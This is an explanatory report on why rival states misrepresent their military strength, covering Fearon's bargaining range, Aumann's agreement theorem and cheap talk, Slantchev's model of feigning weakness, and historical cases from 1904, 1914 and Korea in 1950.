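# Incentives to misrepresent strength and the credibility of exchanged conflict forecasts

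## Conflict forecasts and the honesty that agreement theorems assume

A conflict forecast is an estimate of who would win if two rivals fought. Governments make them before wars, and litigants make them before trials. Each rival normally knows things the other does not, such as the condition of its own troops or the contents of its own files, so their forecasts often disagree. Both lose something by fighting. They could often avoid that loss by comparing forecasts honestly, agreeing on the odds and dividing the disputed prize to match. But a rival may get a larger share by overstating its chances, and the other side knows this. Political scientists and economists have therefore asked when one rival can believe what another reports about a possible fight, and what could make such a report believable.

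A side's *win forecast* is its estimate of the probability that it would win a fight. Its *strength* is whatever it privately knows that changes that probability, and therefore what both sides can expect from fighting. Its *resolve* is its willingness to fight, which depends on how much it values the prize and how little it minds the costs. Resolve affects only that side's own payoff.

### The bargaining range

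Wars destroy value and yet they recur, which is odd if the leaders who start them are rational. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gave this puzzle its standard form. Suppose two players can keep 100 dollars if they agree how to split it. If they fight instead, each pays 20 dollars and has an even chance of winning the full 100. Fighting is therefore worth 30 dollars to each of them (half of 100, minus 20), and neither should accept less. The splits that give both players more than 30 dollars make up the *bargaining range*, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. The range is 40 dollars wide because fighting costs the players 40 dollars together.

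More generally, let A win with probability p, and let c_A and c_B be the two sides' costs as fractions of the prize. A's share can then lie anywhere between p − c_A and p + c_B. Because these costs are relative to the stakes, two states that see little to gain from beating each other have large costs even if neither expects much damage.

The result rests on three fairly weak assumptions. The prize must be divisible, or the sides must be able to make up the difference with money or concessions elsewhere. Neither side can be so fond of risk that it prefers an even chance of the whole prize to a certain half of it. There must also be a true probability of victory, even if neither side knows it.

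The sides bargain on their own forecasts, not on the true probability of winning. Suppose A and B expect to win with probabilities a and b, and fighting would cost them c_A and c_B as shares of the prize. A will accept no less than a − c_A of the prize, and B no less than b − c_B. A settlement is therefore possible only if a + b is no more than 1 + c_A + c_B, which lets the forecasts sum to somewhat more than one. In Fearon's example the limit is 1.4, so two players who each give themselves a 60% chance can still find a split. If each is certain of winning, each wants at least 80 of the 100 dollars, and no split satisfies both. Fearon's historical case is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately.

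Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who held that two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probability. Fearon therefore doesn't count a disagreement as fully rational if it arises because leaders have come to believe their own nationalist rhetoric, or because analysts in two capitals read the same complicated world differently. On this view, only private information can make rational forecasts differ, and the rivals could, in principle, share it with each other.

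### A weak or a strong opponent

In an example invented for this report, A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and fighting would cost each of them 10. B knows whether it is weak or strong, but A knows only that the two are equally likely. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.8 and a strong B with probability 0.4. If the two sides agree on the odds, they settle, and each receives a share of the prize equal to its agreed probability of winning.

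| | A's chance of winning | A's value from fighting | B's value from fighting | Settlement at the agreed odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B is weak | 0.8 | 70 | 10 | A gets 80, B gets 20 |
| B is strong | 0.4 | 30 | 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |

Each settlement sits in the middle of its bargaining range and gives both sides 10 more than a fight.

Now suppose B is strong and neither side communicates. A has to average over the two opponents it might be facing, so it forecasts 0.6 for itself (half of 0.8 plus half of 0.4). B knows its own strength and also forecasts 0.6 for itself. The forecasts sum to 1.2, which is exactly the limit when each side's cost is a tenth of the prize. Each side values fighting at 50 and will not accept less, so the only split acceptable to both is an even one, which gives each side no more than it expects from fighting. If either side's cost of fighting were even slightly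 lower, no acceptable split would be left.

In this example, A's ignorance endangers the peace only when B is stronger than A supposes. If B had been weak, A would still have forecast 0.6, B would have forecast 0.2, and both would have accepted any split giving A between 50 and 90.

### What honest announcements can achieve

A result in economic theory about two people in this position starts from a *common prior*, the probabilities that both hold before either learns anything private. A person's *posterior* is their probability for an event after taking private information into account. In the example, the common prior is that B is equally likely to be weak or strong. A has learned nothing more, so its posterior for "A wins" is 0.6, while a strong B's posterior for the same event is 0.4.

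Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Common knowledge is a demanding condition because both people must know both posteriors, each must know that the other knows them, each must know that the other knows that, and so on without end.

In the proof, each person's information sorts the possible states of the world into cells. The person can tell which cell contains the true state, but cannot tell the states within a cell apart. The proof uses the smallest set of states for which it is common knowledge that the true state is in the set. Each cell of either person lies entirely inside or entirely outside this set. If it is common knowledge that one person's posterior for an event is q, then it must be q in every one of that person's cells inside the set, so the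 probability of the event given the whole set is also q. The same reasoning applies to the other person's posterior. The event has only one probability given the whole set, so the two posteriors must be equal.

Two people can know each other's posteriors and still disagree, as Aumann shows with an example that has four equally likely states. Alice can tell only whether the state is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. Bob can tell only whether or not it is state 4. They are each estimating the probability that the state is 1 or 4, and the true state is 1. Alice's posterior is then 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each can work out the other's. The posteriors can differ because they are not common knowledge. Bob cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 Alice would not know whether his posterior was 1/3 or 1, so Bob does not know that Alice knows it.

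Speaking aloud repairs this. Bob announces 1/3, which publicly rules out state 4. If the true state were 3, Alice would now know it, and her posterior would fall to 0. Instead she announces 1/2. Bob therefore rules out state 3 as well, moves to 1/2, and they agree. (Alice's number was 1/2 all along, and hearing her announce it still taught Bob something.)

*We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) turned this back-and-forth into a general procedure. Two people take turns announcing their posteriors, each revising after hearing the other's. If they share a common prior and each person's information has finitely many cells, they must converge on the same posterior, even though neither explains the evidence behind the numbers. The announcements don't always show progress toward agreement. For any number n, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting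 posteriors for n − 1 steps and then agree.

Two people can agree without having pooled what they know. Kong and Schoenebeck (2022) give a simple example in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*. Alice and Bob each flip a coin in private, then forecast the probability that the coins differ. Both honestly say 0.5, so they agree at once, although together they had enough information to be certain. The same could happen in war if an attack succeeds only through the pass the defender left unfortified, and each side knows only its own choice of pass. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare, in the sense that with probability 1 their procedure takes two people in one step to the posterior they would have reached by sharing their information directly.

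An exchange that must end eventually could still take too long to be useful. Aaronson proved in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two people need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. Two rivals who want to be within 0.1 of each other with probability 0.9 therefore need at most 1,000 messages. The bound does not depend on how much either of them knows, and a limit of the same order holds if they send only "high", "low" or "medium" instead of exact numbers. The proof tracks the average square of the current estimates, which cannot rise above 1. As long as the two still disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises that average by more than δε².

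The invented rivals need only two messages. A announces that it would win with probability 0.6. B, being strong, announces that A would win with probability 0.4 (and B with probability 0.6). A weak B would have said 0.8, so A concludes that B is strong and lowers its own forecast to 0.4. A's value from fighting drops from 50 to 30 while B's stays at 50, so the range of settlements both would accept widens from a single point to 20. They settle at 40 for A and 60 for B. The total of 100 is 20 more than the two would have had between them after a fight.

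### Where honesty comes in

Everything in that exchange depended on A treating B's report of "0.4" as B's actual posterior. Each of the results above requires the same step.

Aumann's theorem concerns posteriors that are already common knowledge, however they became so. The assumption of honesty enters when Aumann explains how two people might get there. He says that they "tell each other their posteriors and trust each other". The proof does not cover two people who talk without trust.

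The announcement procedure is honest by definition. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) formally state the rule that a listener who hears a number discards every state of the world in which the speaker's posterior would have been a different number. This inference is sound only if the speaker always reports the actual posterior. If a weak B said "0.4", A would discard the true state and keep the false one.

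Aaronson states the assumption in his first sentence, which says Aumann's theorem is about "honest, rational Bayesian agents". In his protocols, the function that determines what a speaker says from what the speaker knows is fixed in advance and known to both sides. He also describes a consequence, due to the economist Robin Hanson, that shows how much trust the model involves. If Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. Few people expect to move a friend that far in an argument, let alone an adversary, and a listener who moves that far gives the speaker a strong incentive to deceive.

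More recent work relaxes nearly every assumption except honesty. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) recovers Aaronson's bound for machine-learning models that talk with a human, such as a doctor, about one case after another. It replaces the common prior and full rationality with a kind of calibration. Over all the cases in which the model answered a given human estimate with, say, 0.7, the outcomes must average 0.7, and the same must hold for the human's answers. The basic version defines each message as the sender's actual prediction. Both parties see the true outcome after every case, so a habitual liar would usually fail the calibration test. Rivals who settle have no such check, because they never find out who would have won.

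The assumption of a common prior is also open to attack. Aaronson lists dishonesty and mistrust among more than a dozen reasons why real people go on disagreeing, but he ultimately blames the common prior, which he calls "fundamentally misguided" as an account of where disagreement comes from. Without a common prior, honest reports do not guarantee a settlement between rivals. If A believed that it would beat even a strong B with probability 0.6, B could truthfully report its strength and A could believe it, yet their forecasts would still sum to 1.2. Aumann also observed that people who respect each other's opinions disagree heartily about probabilities, and suggested that each may suspect the other of systematic bias. Still, dishonesty seems the more pressing worry when two parties are dividing a prize, because each side's share depends directly on what the other believes, whereas friends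 who argue about quantum computers gain little by misstating their beliefs.

Agreement theorems leave out the motive to misrepresent strength. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (2023) says that work on pooling private information through agreement protocols "does not consider incentives" and leaves open how to draw out people's true beliefs. The paper proposes a payment scheme to fill this gap.

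Rivals might learn enough without announcing anything. Fey and Ramsay argued in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007) that when both sides are willing to fight, each should infer that it has underrated its opponent or overrated itself, and so settle. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), dispute the assumptions behind this argument, especially the assumption that either side can impose peace on an opponent who would rather fight.

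Fearon reasoned that leaders with private information should know their own estimates are suspect, because they lack the other side's information. Both sides could gain by sharing what they know, since they would then have the same military estimate and could see which bargains both prefer to war. A disagreement about relative power therefore explains a war only if we can also say "what prevents states from sharing private information". His answer begins with the fact that rivals want a favourable share of the prize as well as peace, and a false report may get them one.

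## Why a weak rival claims to be strong, and why the claim then says nothing

In the invented dispute over a prize of 100, a weak B that admits its weakness gets 20. If it claims to be strong and A believes it, it gets 60. The claim is *cheap talk*, a statement that B can make without penalty, that binds nobody and that can't be checked. If A ignores the claim and offers 20 anyway, a weak B will still accept, because a fight is worth only 10 to it. A weak B therefore loses nothing by claiming strength and may gain 40.

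Honest reporting can last only if it meets an *incentive constraint*: each side must do at least as well by telling the truth as by lying. A strong B meets the constraint. It gets 60 by telling the truth, whereas if it posed as weak, A would offer it 20, and it would refuse and fight for an expected 50. Some strong rivals have reasons to understate their strength, but B has none in this example. A weak B fails the constraint by 40, because it would get 20 by telling the truth and 60 by posing as strong.

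### What A does with the claim

A can work out that both types of B will claim to be strong, so the claim leaves A with the same even odds on B's type. A therefore has to make both types the same offer. Suppose it chooses between the two settlements it would have reached if B were honest, which give B 60 or 20. Offering 60 leaves A with 40 whichever type B is. Offering 20 leaves A with 80 if B is weak and accepts, or 30 if B is strong and fights, for an average of 55. So A offers 20, and war comes half the time. A wouldn't do better with an offer in between, because a strong B accepts nothing below 50, and offering 50 would leave A with 50, which is less than 55.

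A weak B gains nothing by lying, since it ends up with the 20 it could have had by telling the truth. When B is strong, the fight leaves A with 30 instead of 40 and B with 50 instead of 60. The strong B loses 10 even though it told the truth, because a weak B would have made the same claim. Better wording wouldn't help, since a weak B could copy any statement that A was prepared to believe. Fearon sees the same difficulty in Japan's position before the war of 1904. The Japanese government knew far better than Russia what a decade of military reform and training had achieved, but Russia would have had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its forces.

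In an equilibrium, neither side could gain by changing only its own strategy, given beliefs that fit both strategies. In the one just described, B's message does not depend on what B knows, so A learns nothing from it and responds to every message in the same way. B therefore has no reason to choose its message carefully. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*. One always exists when messages don't directly affect payoffs, since people can always ignore each other, so its existence alone doesn't show that talk is useless. There might be a better equilibrium in which B's message reveals at least some of what B knows.

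Partial honesty doesn't help A and B. Suppose a quarter of weak Bs lie and the rest admit they are weak. Every strong B also claims to be strong, so A is 80% sure that a B making the claim is telling the truth. At 80%, A does equally well by offering 20 or 60. If more than a quarter of weak Bs lie, A does better by offering 20 to everyone, as before. If fewer lie, A does better by offering 60 to anyone who claims to be strong, and then every weak B wants to lie. So B's claim can raise A's belief that B is strong from 50% to 80% without leading A to offer more.

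### Fearon's model of a free announcement

Fearon proved a general version of this result. In his model, A moves first and takes as much of the disputed prize as it likes. B sees what A has taken, then either acquiesces or goes to war to reverse it. Let x be the share A takes, and let p, c_A and c_B again be A's chance of winning and the two sides' costs. If B acquiesces, it keeps 1 − x. If it fights, it can expect 1 − p − c_B. B therefore fights when x − p, the amount by which A's share exceeds its chance of winning, is greater than c_B.

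If A knew c_B, it would take exactly p + c_B, which B would just barely accept, and there would be no war. But A doesn't know c_B. The more A takes, the more it gains if B gives way, but the more likely B is to fight. Fearon shows that under broad conditions, and provided A's own costs of war are not too large, A's best choice carries some risk of war, even though A judges the odds correctly.

Fearon then lets B speak before A moves. B knows its own costs and can announce anything about its foreign policy, such as which interests it would go to war over. The announcement changes nobody's payoffs. Suppose that A would have a single best demand without talk, and that A does not pick its demand at random. Then in every equilibrium A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

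The proof in Fearon's appendix starts by showing that A never answers a message with a demand that is certain to bring war. A can always demand p, which every B accepts because war would give B at most 1 − p, even if fighting cost it nothing. That demand guarantees A a payoff of p, while war would give it only p − c_A.

Every message B actually uses must lead A to make the same demand. Suppose instead that A demands less when B talks tough and more when B talks mildly. Since A never makes a demand that is certain to bring war, at least one kind of B that talks mildly must accept the larger demand. But that B would keep more of the prize by talking tough, so it would not talk mildly. The only Bs still talking mildly would be those that would fight in any case. The larger demand would then be certain to bring war, and A never makes such a demand.

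The demand that A makes after every message is also the one A would have made without any talk. After each message, it is A's best choice given what A then believes. The average of those beliefs, weighted by how often B sends each message, is what A believed at the start. A demand that is best after every message is therefore also best under A's initial beliefs. By assumption, only one demand is best under those beliefs, so A makes it with or without talk, and the same kinds of B fight in both cases.

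The article's main text states the result for uncertainty about either B's capabilities or its costs, but the appendix proves it only for uncertainty about B's costs. In the proof, both sides know p and B is hiding its resolve, whereas in the running example B is hiding its strength. The argument still works there, but its first step has to change because A's own value from fighting now depends on which B it faces. If A answered a message with a demand that every B sending it would refuse, A could do better by demanding the most that the weakest of those Bs would accept. A would gain by settling with that B and do no worse against the others, so A still never makes a demand that is certain to bring war. The rest of the proof is unchanged. Under Fearon's rules, which let A press B down to the least it will accept, A in the example can demand either 90, which is worth 60 on average, or 50.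 It demands 90, and war again comes half the time.

Fearon conjectured that there is no equilibrium in which A randomizes among demands. He found no counterexample but could not rule one out. He also noted that A's beliefs may change with the message, as they do when some weak Bs confess, as long as A's behaviour does not. The model covers a single encounter with one take-it-or-leave-it demand. Fearon acknowledged that announcements with no direct effect on payoffs can matter in other kinds of bargaining, that rivals who meet repeatedly may build reputations, and that an announcement can carry information if making it lowers the sender's payoff.

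### When most rivals are strong

Lying does not always lead to war. In the example, A's decision depends on the share s of rivals that are strong. Offering 20 is worth 80 − 50s to A, while conceding 60 is always worth 40, so the two are equal when s is 0.8.

| Share of rivals that are strong | A's value from offering 20 | A's value from conceding 60 | Chance of war | A's value if B reported honestly |
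|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55 | 40 | 50% | 60 |
| 70% | 45 | 40 | 70% | 52 |
| 80% | 40 | 40 | 0 if A concedes | 48 |
| 90% | 35 | 40 | 0 | 44 |

When 80% of rivals are strong, A loses nothing by conceding 60 to everyone who claims to be strong, and when the share is higher, A does better by conceding. A weak B that claims to be strong then also gets 60. Bluffing costs A money (4 on average when 90% of rivals are strong) but doesn't lead to war. The claim doesn't persuade A of anything, since A would have made the same offer without it.

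When the share of strong rivals is below 80%, A still finds it worthwhile to refuse. As that share rises from 50% to 70%, the claim of strength becomes more likely to be true, but war also becomes more likely because more of the rivals A refuses are ready to fight.

### Why better forecasting does not repair a false report

Both sides in the example already forecast as well as their information allows. Better analysts or software on B's side would not change what B gains from a false report.

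Better knowledge on B's side can make war more likely. If B could not tell whether it was weak or strong, both sides would give A a 0.6 chance of winning. They could then settle at 60 for A and 40 for B, which each prefers to a fight worth 50 to A and 30 to B, so there would never be a war. Once B learns its own strength, and A knows that it has, war happens half the time. Hiring one excellent forecaster to serve both sides would not help if the forecaster had to rely on B's account of its own army, because a weak B would give the same account as a strong one.

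A would benefit from information that doesn't pass through B. If A had scouts who could tell a weak B from a strong one nine times out of ten, it would concede 60 whenever they reported a strong B and offer 20 otherwise. War would come only when the scouts mistook a strong B for a weak one, which would happen 5% of the time. Scouts who were right three times out of four would make no difference, because A has to be at least 80% sure that B is strong before it concedes, and a report from these scouts would leave it only 75% sure.

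Fearon himself doubted that secrets explain real disagreements about strength as much as the model supposes. If leaders often went to war because each side was hiding its strength, a rational leader whose opponent stood firm should sometimes conclude that the opponent's army was better than expected. Fearon knew of no clear case of a leader reasoning this way in a crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's resolve. He thought the difficulty of analysing a future war might be a more important source of disagreement about relative power than private information. Where he is right, better forecasting could prevent some wars, because the disagreement comes from errors in analysis rather than misreported strength.

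### Russian warnings in July 1914

Fearon's main historical case of disbelieved warnings concerns resolve. On 28 June 1914 a Bosnian Serb assassin killed the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Germany promised to back whatever Austria chose to do about Serbia. The great danger was that Russia, which saw itself as the protector of the Slavic peoples, would fight on Serbia's side.

On 21 July Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threatening language or military measures against Serbia. Fearon argues that this warning had little effect in Berlin because German leaders knew that Russia had a motive to say such things whether or not it meant them. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Gottfried von Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". On 26 July Chancellor Theobald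 von Bethmann Hollweg feared that other powers would disbelieve Germany for the same reason. He told his assistant that France and Britain might back Russia because they thought Germany was bluffing when it said that its mobilization meant war.

Bethmann did not want to reveal how strongly Germany was backing Austria, since that would have made Germany look like the aggressor at home and in Britain. He therefore avoided asking Britain directly what it would do and pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference. Fearon suggests that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

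In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), a forum on the origins of the war, Marc Trachtenberg rereads Jagow's letter. In his reading, Jagow thought Russia would want to avoid war for now because it would not be ready to strike for a few years, so Austria's quarrel with Serbia could stay local. The German historian Fritz Fischer had read the letter in nearly the opposite way, as an argument for fighting Russia before it was too late. According to Trachtenberg, most historians now accept that German leaders believed in a local war at least early in the crisis. *The Illusion of Limited War* (Jarausch, 2012), a reprint of the 1969 article from which Fearon took Bethmann's remark about bluffing, quotes a general's diary entry for 5 July that records the prevailing view among the Kaiser's advisers that the Russians, although friends of Serbia, would not intervene.

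This supports Fearon on the main point, that Berlin expected Russia to give way and that words alone did little to change its mind. It is less clear that words failed because Russia had a motive to bluff. Berlin had formed its view more than two weeks before the warning of 21 July, and in his letter Jagow based it largely on the state of the Russian army. Even if Berlin had never thought about Russia's incentives, it might have dismissed the warning just because it conflicted with the general staff's reports.

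Dale Copeland raises a more serious challenge in his reply to Trachtenberg, in the forum edited by Jervis and colleagues. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local one because this might be its last good chance to fight before Russia grew too strong. If he is right, even a believable Russian warning would have changed nothing, and July 1914 is a poor example of failed communication.

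*July Crisis 1914*, by the historian Annika Mombauer in 1914-1918-online, reports that there is still no consensus on the origins of the First World War. In her own reading, most decision-makers in Vienna and Berlin did not want a European war but were willing to risk one. The Kaiser told the Austrian ambassador on 5 July that Russia would be hostile in any case, and that Germany would stand by Austria even if it came to war with Russia. Jarausch describes a similar calculation by Bethmann, who hoped for a local war and thought a continental war about equally likely. The general staff promised a good chance of winning a continental war, and only British intervention seemed to him an unacceptable danger.

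This willingness to take risks fits Fearon's model, in which A makes a demand that it knows some rivals will resist, and sometimes meets one that does. Austria's conduct fits less well, because A wants as much as it can get without a fight. According to 1914-1918-online, nearly all of Austria's ministers dismissed a purely diplomatic success as worthless, and Vienna then wrote an ultimatum that it meant Serbia to reject.

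Germany's most damaging misjudgement concerned Britain. On 23 July Bethmann assured the Kaiser that Britain was unlikely to enter the war immediately, and he tried to restrain Austria only at the last minute, once British involvement had become clear. But for most of the crisis Britain gave Berlin no firm warning that it could have disbelieved, because Grey's cabinet was divided and he could not commit it to fight until Germany violated Belgian neutrality. The case therefore differs from Fearon's model, in which B always knows its own resolve, because the British government did not yet know in July 1914 what it would do.

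## Why a strong rival may hide its strength

So far a strong B has had no reason to look weak, because it wins a fight with probability 0.6 whatever A believes about its strength. But opponents usually prepare for the enemy they expect. Suppose A can spend 5 on extra preparation before a fight, which cuts a strong B's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.4 but leaves a weak B's chance at 0.2. A fight is then worth 50 to a strong B if A is unprepared and 30 if A is prepared.

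A strong B would like A to think it is strong while they bargain, because A will then concede more. But if they fight, B would be better off if A had thought it was weak and so had not prepared. B can't achieve both, because A will still remember during the war what it learned while bargaining. Fearon (1995) noted that states conceal their capabilities as well as exaggerate them, but added that the theory behind this still needed to be worked out. Slantchev (2010) provided a model in *Feigning Weakness*.

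### Slantchev's model of a feint

In Slantchev's model, only B knows B's strength. B moves first and demands a share of the prize. If A accepts, the dispute ends. If A refuses, A decides whether to pay for extra preparation, and then the two sides fight.

Whether A prepares depends on how likely it thinks B is to be strong. Let k be the cost of preparing, and let d_s and d_w be the amounts by which preparation lowers B's chance of winning when B is strong and when B is weak. A prepares when its belief that B is strong exceeds (k − d_w)/(d_s − d_w). In the example this is 5/20, or 25%. A's belief starts at 50%, so it will prepare unless B's demand lowers that belief to 25% or less.

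B has two demands worth making, 40 and 55. The higher one is the most that A would concede to a B it knew to be strong, because a prepared fight against a strong B is worth 45 to A. In the equilibrium that Slantchev calls a feint, a weak B always demands 40, while a strong B demands 40 a third of the time and 55 otherwise. A always accepts 40. It refuses 55 in 60% of cases, and then prepares and fights.

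Neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone. A strong B that demands 55 has a 60% chance of a fight worth 30 and a 40% chance of getting 55, which averages 40, the same as it gets by demanding 40. A weak B would average only 28 by demanding 55, so it doesn't bluff. Of every six Bs, three weak ones and one strong one demand 40, so when A hears that demand, its belief that B is strong falls from 50% to 25%. At 25%, A expects 60 from a fight whether or not it prepares, and accepting the demand also leaves it with 60.

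Three conditions make this possible. Preparation must be worthwhile against a strong B but not against a weak one, or A would make the same choice whatever it believed about B's strength. A must also be suspicious enough at the start to prepare, since otherwise a strong B would have no need to reassure it. Finally, a weak B must be willing to make the modest demand too, which it may not be if that demand carries a high risk of war.

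How often a strong B feigns weakness depends on the circumstances, and not always in the direction one would guess.

| Change to the example | Belief above which A prepares | Strong Bs that feign weakness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Preparation costs A 10 instead of 5 | 50% | All |
| Preparation cuts a strong B's chance of winning by 25 points instead of 20 | 20% | 1 in 4 |
| 80% of rivals are strong instead of 50% | 25% | 1 in 12 |

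In the third row surprise is worth more to B, yet B attempts it less often. A has more to lose from being caught out, so it prepares on a slighter suspicion, and fewer strong Bs can hide among the weak ones before A becomes suspicious. The last row follows from the same arithmetic, because there are fewer weak Bs to hide among. (Slantchev's text says that feints become more likely as A grows more pessimistic, but his formula gives the opposite.)

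With these figures a feint never leads to a surprise attack, because A always accepts 40. A strong B would do better to attack an unprepared A, since the attack is worth 50 to B, but under Slantchev's rules the game ends once A accepts. A real rival could take the 40 and attack anyway.

Feints become more dangerous when war costs less. If fighting cost each side less than 5, a strong B would expect more from fighting even a prepared A than from having its modest demand accepted. Slantchev shows that B would then feign weakness only if A sometimes refused the modest demand and went to war unprepared, which is the outcome B would be hoping for.

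This is the least secure part of the theory. Slantchev also built a version in which both sides choose how hard to fight, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. A strong B still has a motive to hide its strength in that version, because the more firmly A believes that B is strong, the harder A fights and the worse B does. But he found no equilibrium with a lure, and conjectured that the formula for winning was the reason. The original model also has other equilibria, including one in which every strong B reveals its strength. Slantchev favours the feint partly because B does better in it. Lindsey (2015), in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War*, adds that a strong B in this model would give up the feint if it could attach free proof of its strength to its demand. In the example, it would then get 55 instead of 40.

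### China's silence in 1950

A *costly signal* is an action that reveals strength or resolve because a weaker or less resolved side would not find it worth taking. A rival that could have sent such a signal and didn't may still be strong. In the example, if A assumed that every B making the modest demand was weak, it would be wrong about one in four of them.

Slantchev's main historical case is the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, the United States had to decide whether to push on into North Korea and judge whether China would intervene if it did. American officials looked for the preparations China would have made if it were serious about intervening. They saw no large troop movements across the Yalu River and no sign that Beijing was preparing for air raids. China issued warnings, but through state media and a diplomatic channel that the Americans distrusted. At one point it said that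 South Korean troops could cross the 38th parallel if American troops stayed south of it, which looks like a modest demand.

In late November the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops. But China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid by day, and any who had to march in daylight stood still when an aircraft appeared. On 24 November General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive he expected to end the war by Christmas, but a Chinese counterattack defeated the offensive.

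Slantchev argues that China gave up a chance to deter the Americans to keep the advantage of surprise if deterrence failed. Open mobilization might have made the threat believable, but it would have exposed the troops to American air power. Others think that China wanted to fight, in which case its secrecy needs no special explanation. Slantchev doubts this, though he concedes that war may have been unavoidable by November.

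Concealment also limits what the concealing side can learn. When rivals exchange forecasts honestly, each treats the other's confidence as evidence and revises its own estimate. But if B has persuaded A that B is weak, the high chance of winning that A announces reflects B's deception and gives B no reason to doubt its own forecast. Slantchev suggests that in such a case only fighting may bring the two estimates together.

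### Japan and Russia in 1904

Russia and Japan went to war in 1904 over Korea and Manchuria. They had exchanged proposals through 1903, and Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but the Tsar and his advisers made no real concessions. They didn't want a war, which they saw as a costly diversion of resources to the wrong part of the world. But they thought Russia would almost certainly win one, as did most European observers, and they concluded that Japan would not dare to attack.

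On 4 February 1904 Japan's imperial council decided to go to war. The Japanese chief of staff gave his side even odds and Russia was nearly certain of victory, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning summed to nearly 1.5. Japanese leaders were not especially confident, and the navy asked for two more weeks to improve the odds at sea.

Fearon attributes much of this gap to what Japan knew and Russia didn't. Japan's far better intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and it had planned an offensive to exploit them. Among the European powers, only Japan's new ally Britain had much idea how good the Japanese army was. Since Japan was willing to compromise, it might have gained by correcting Russia's estimate.

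But Russia wouldn't have believed a bare claim of strength, since a weak Japan could have made the same claim. Japan could have been more persuasive by explaining how it intended to win, but this would have shown Russia what to guard against. Japan's even odds already depended on a prompt attack, and a warning would have made them worse.

Japan attacked the Russian fleet at Port Arthur by surprise later that month. The surprise clearly helped, but it was far from decisive on its own. According to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Japan’s Strategic Decision to Attack the Russian Fleet in Manchuria, 1904*, the attack did not destroy the whole squadron, and the Japanese fleet suffered serious casualties. The attack still secured the lines of communication that Japan needed for its victories in the first year of the war.

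The case is better evidence for the trade-off than for a deliberate feint. Fearon does not suggest that Japan softened its demands to look weak. He quotes the historian Ian Nish, who thought Russian contempt for the Japanese military might have come from a policy of secrecy. Nish attributed that policy to the long-standing coolness between the two countries.

Secrecy alone may not explain the war. European observers shared Russia's low opinion of Japan, which suggests that prejudice may have mattered as much as missing information. Japan also had a deadline. The Center for Maritime Strategy reports that Japan did not expect Russia's Baltic fleet to be able to reinforce Port Arthur before October 1904. Even if Russia had believed everything Japan could tell it, Japan would have had to worry that Russia would reopen any settlement once its reinforcements arrived. Fearon treats this inability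 to commit to future restraint as a separate cause of war, and better communication about strength would not have removed it.

### Reading a forecast that may be wrong in either direction

If rivals only ever exaggerated their strength, A would doubt claims of strength but could believe admissions of weakness, because nobody would make one falsely. Once strong rivals have a reason to feign weakness, A can't rely on those admissions either.

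Suppose A asks B for its win forecast and B answers 0.4. B could be a weak rival that raised its true forecast from 0.2, or a strong one that lowered it from 0.6. If A always subtracts 0.2 to correct for boasting, it will estimate B's chance at 0.2 in both cases. That estimate is right for the weak B but 0.4 too low for the strong B, while taking the answer at face value would have been only 0.2 too low for the strong B.

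A may still learn something from B's report if it knows how often each type of B would make that report, but these frequencies change with the situation. In the original example, the modest demand lowers A's belief that B is strong from 50% to 25%. If preparation cost A 10, every type of B would make the modest demand, and A would learn nothing from it. A would then have to interpret the same demand differently because its own costs had changed.

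A rival can also have a military motive to look strong. In Lindsey's model, A has to guard against one kind of attack or another, and a weak B gains if A guards against an attack that B can't carry out. His example is the French seizure of Minorca in 1756. France kept pretending to prepare an invasion in its Channel ports, although it had no troop transports there. Britain kept an unnecessarily strong fleet at home and left Minorca with too few defenders. Lindsey found no evidence that this exaggerated fear made Britain more willing to concede anything.

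In Lindsey's model, war happens only when both weak and strong types of B sometimes fight, so B's willingness to fight doesn't prove that it is strong. This weakens Fey and Ramsay's argument that if both sides are willing to fight, each should infer that it has misjudged the odds.

### When each lie pays

Hiding strength is useful when a fight is likely and the opponent could counter that strength if it knew about it. Before the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq and the United States had similar expectations of a direct assault on Kuwait, in which American planners expected to suffer 10,000 casualties. The planners expected 3,000 to 5,000 from a wide sweep through the desert to the west, as long as it surprised Iraq. The United States could easily have shown Iraq that the route was passable, but Iraq could then have moved its troops. Lindsey cites a survey of 63 attempted surprise attacks between 1914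 and 1968, nearly three-quarters of which involved surprise about the direction or place of the attack.

A side must also be able to keep its strength secret. Slantchev suggests that democracies may be worse at this, because public debate shows whether a leader is willing to fight. An unresolved leader then gets worse terms, and a resolved one has to run a greater risk of war to get good terms.

Rivals may deliberately create some of the uncertainty about their strength. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, studied rivals who begin with no secrets and choose how much to invest in their forces before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about its exact military capacity, even though this creates a risk of war.

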